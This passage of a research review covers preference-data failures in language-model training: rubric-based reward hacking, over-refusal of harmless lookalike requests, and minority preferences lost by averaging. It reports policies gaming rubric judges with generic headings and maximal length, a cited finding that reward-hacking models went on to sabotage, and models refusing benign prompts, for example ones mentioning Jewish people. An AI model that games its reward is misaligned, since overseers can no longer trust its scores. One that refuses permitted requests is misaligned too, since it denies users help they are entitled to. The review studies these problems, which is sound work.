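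Both scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

Many criteria were generic, such as "well-organized", and appeared in the rubrics for many prompts. A policy can satisfy them by using the same headings and bullet points for every question. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of such headings and bullet points, and every science answer reached the length limit.

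Yang and colleagues' remedy is to ignore a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick earns reward every time. Dropping half the criteria raised the average gold score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The peaks hardly changed, and the science score still fell by 16.4 points after its peak. Nearly all the results come from single training runs, and the gold judge is itself a language model. However, if the gold judge were merely stricter by a fixed amount, its scores would not fall while the proxy scores rose.

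*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of reward hacking. The judge may wrongly decide that an answer meets a criterion, which resembles a misleading label, or the rubric may have no criterion for a serious flaw, which resembles a missing label. The researchers trained policies with a weak judge and a strong one, then used three leading models to compare the results.

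The share of newly credited medical criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge. Even with the strong judge, the policy exploited gaps in the rubrics. The three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they judged answers without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that rewarded including something, and under 9% was on criteria that penalised errors or unwanted content.

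These runs allow a rough estimate of how much each cause contributed. The three models rated overall quality on a seven-point scale without using the rubrics. In medicine, training lowered the rating by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the drops were 1.65 and 0.31. Using the strong judge made the drop 58% smaller in medicine and 81% smaller in science. The rest comes from gaps in the rubrics and the strong judge's remaining mistakes. The percentages could easily differ in other settings, because each condition was run only once and only models judged the quality.

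Narrow preference data are thus one of several causes of reward hacking. Nobody has made a similar estimate for reward models trained on human comparisons, but doing so would be fairly simple. Researchers could collect answers from an optimised policy that its reward model overrates, show them to ordinary annotators, and then have experts check them. The share that annotators reject would measure missing labels, and the share that only experts reject would measure misleading ones.

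### Refusing harmless requests

Narrow preference data can also do harm without reward hacking. One example is over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a dangerous one. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models, many of them a few years old. The models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of the prompts in a benchmark of harmless requests that look risky.

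Across the 21 models, the rate of over-refusal was almost uncorrelated with the rate of harmful answers, so these refusals are not simply a side effect of making models safer. One Qwen model refused 0.80% of the harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 0.16% of the toxic ones. Refusals also affected some groups more than others. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, and an earlier Llama model refused to reply to a user who said they were proud to be Jewish.

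Preference data are a likely explanation. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues audited the comparisons published by Bai and colleagues and found that the words "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more frequent in the part about harmful requests than in the part about helpfulness. A model trained on such data is trained on few ordinary conversations that contain those words, so it may learn to treat the words themselves as a sign of harm.

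The auditors also read about 4,200 of the replies that crowdworkers had preferred as less harmful. Only 11.8% were acceptable, while 44.5% were useless (nonsense, for example) and 43.7% were harmful but less so than the alternative. The labels are accurate about which answer was worse, but the audit confirms that the data contained few good replies to harmful requests.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) identifies which features of harmful requests trigger refusals, then generates harmless requests with the same features. Training with 248 of these examples gave a better balance of safety and helpfulness than training with about 22,000 generic ones. As in the example with accuracy and length, the added data separated two features that had always occurred together.

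But missing data cannot be the whole explanation. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, studied training that included correct, helpful answers to lookalikes, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Updates from harmful requests pushed the model in similar directions, which were closer to the updates that would teach it to refuse the lookalikes than to those that would teach it to help. The team therefore removed the main refusal directions from the lookalikes' updates and trained the model to represent the two kinds of request differently. This reduced over-refusal while preserving safety. The labels were present, correct and from the right setting, so none of the three faults accounts for the problem.

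### Preferences that nobody sampled

A dataset can also leave out what some people want. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers that expressed different values, such as religious or secular ones. Their choices varied widely within every country, but 21 language models answering the same prompts in English covered only 41% of the preferences.

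Recruiting more varied annotators does not solve this if the answers they compare are all alike. Someone grieving may want an answer that draws on their faith, but they cannot choose one if every answer is secular. When the researchers drew four answers at random from a model, only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values. Asking the model to write four answers with diverse values raised the share to 60%. Policies trained on these more varied sets learned preferences that policies trained on the usual sets did not, even when the usual answers came from 21 different models.

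Reward models also match the opinions of some groups better than others. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the scores of seven open reward models with the opinions of survey respondents. Some models matched respondents better overall than others did, but the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, tended to be similar across models. Prompting a reward model to take a particular group's view did not correct the bias. The study does not trace the bias to the preference data, so part of it may come from the underlying language models.

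*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) objects that developers average everyone's preferences into a single reward model, which erases conflicts between them. This problem remains even with perfect sampling. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A and 30% prefer answer B, and the starting policy gives them equally often. The fitted reward gap is 0.85. At λ = 1 the policy gives B 30% of the time, but at λ = 0.1 it gives B about once in 4,800 answers. The 30% who prefer B hardly ever get it, even though the labels are complete and accurate. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that a single default could not suit all of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users. More labels cannot fix this, but separate settings or models for different users might.

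Reward hacking is probably the gravest of these harms for a system that acts on its own. Zhao and colleagues cite research in which models that had learned to hack their rewards went on to commit sabotage. For a chatbot, it is less clear which harm is worst. OpenAI noticed its sycophantic update within days, whereas poor service to a small group barely changes an average rating and can persist for years. Limiting optimisation does not reliably help that group either. If 30% of people prefer answer B but the starting policy gives it only 1% of the time, the trained policy gives it 0.4% of the time even at λ = 1.
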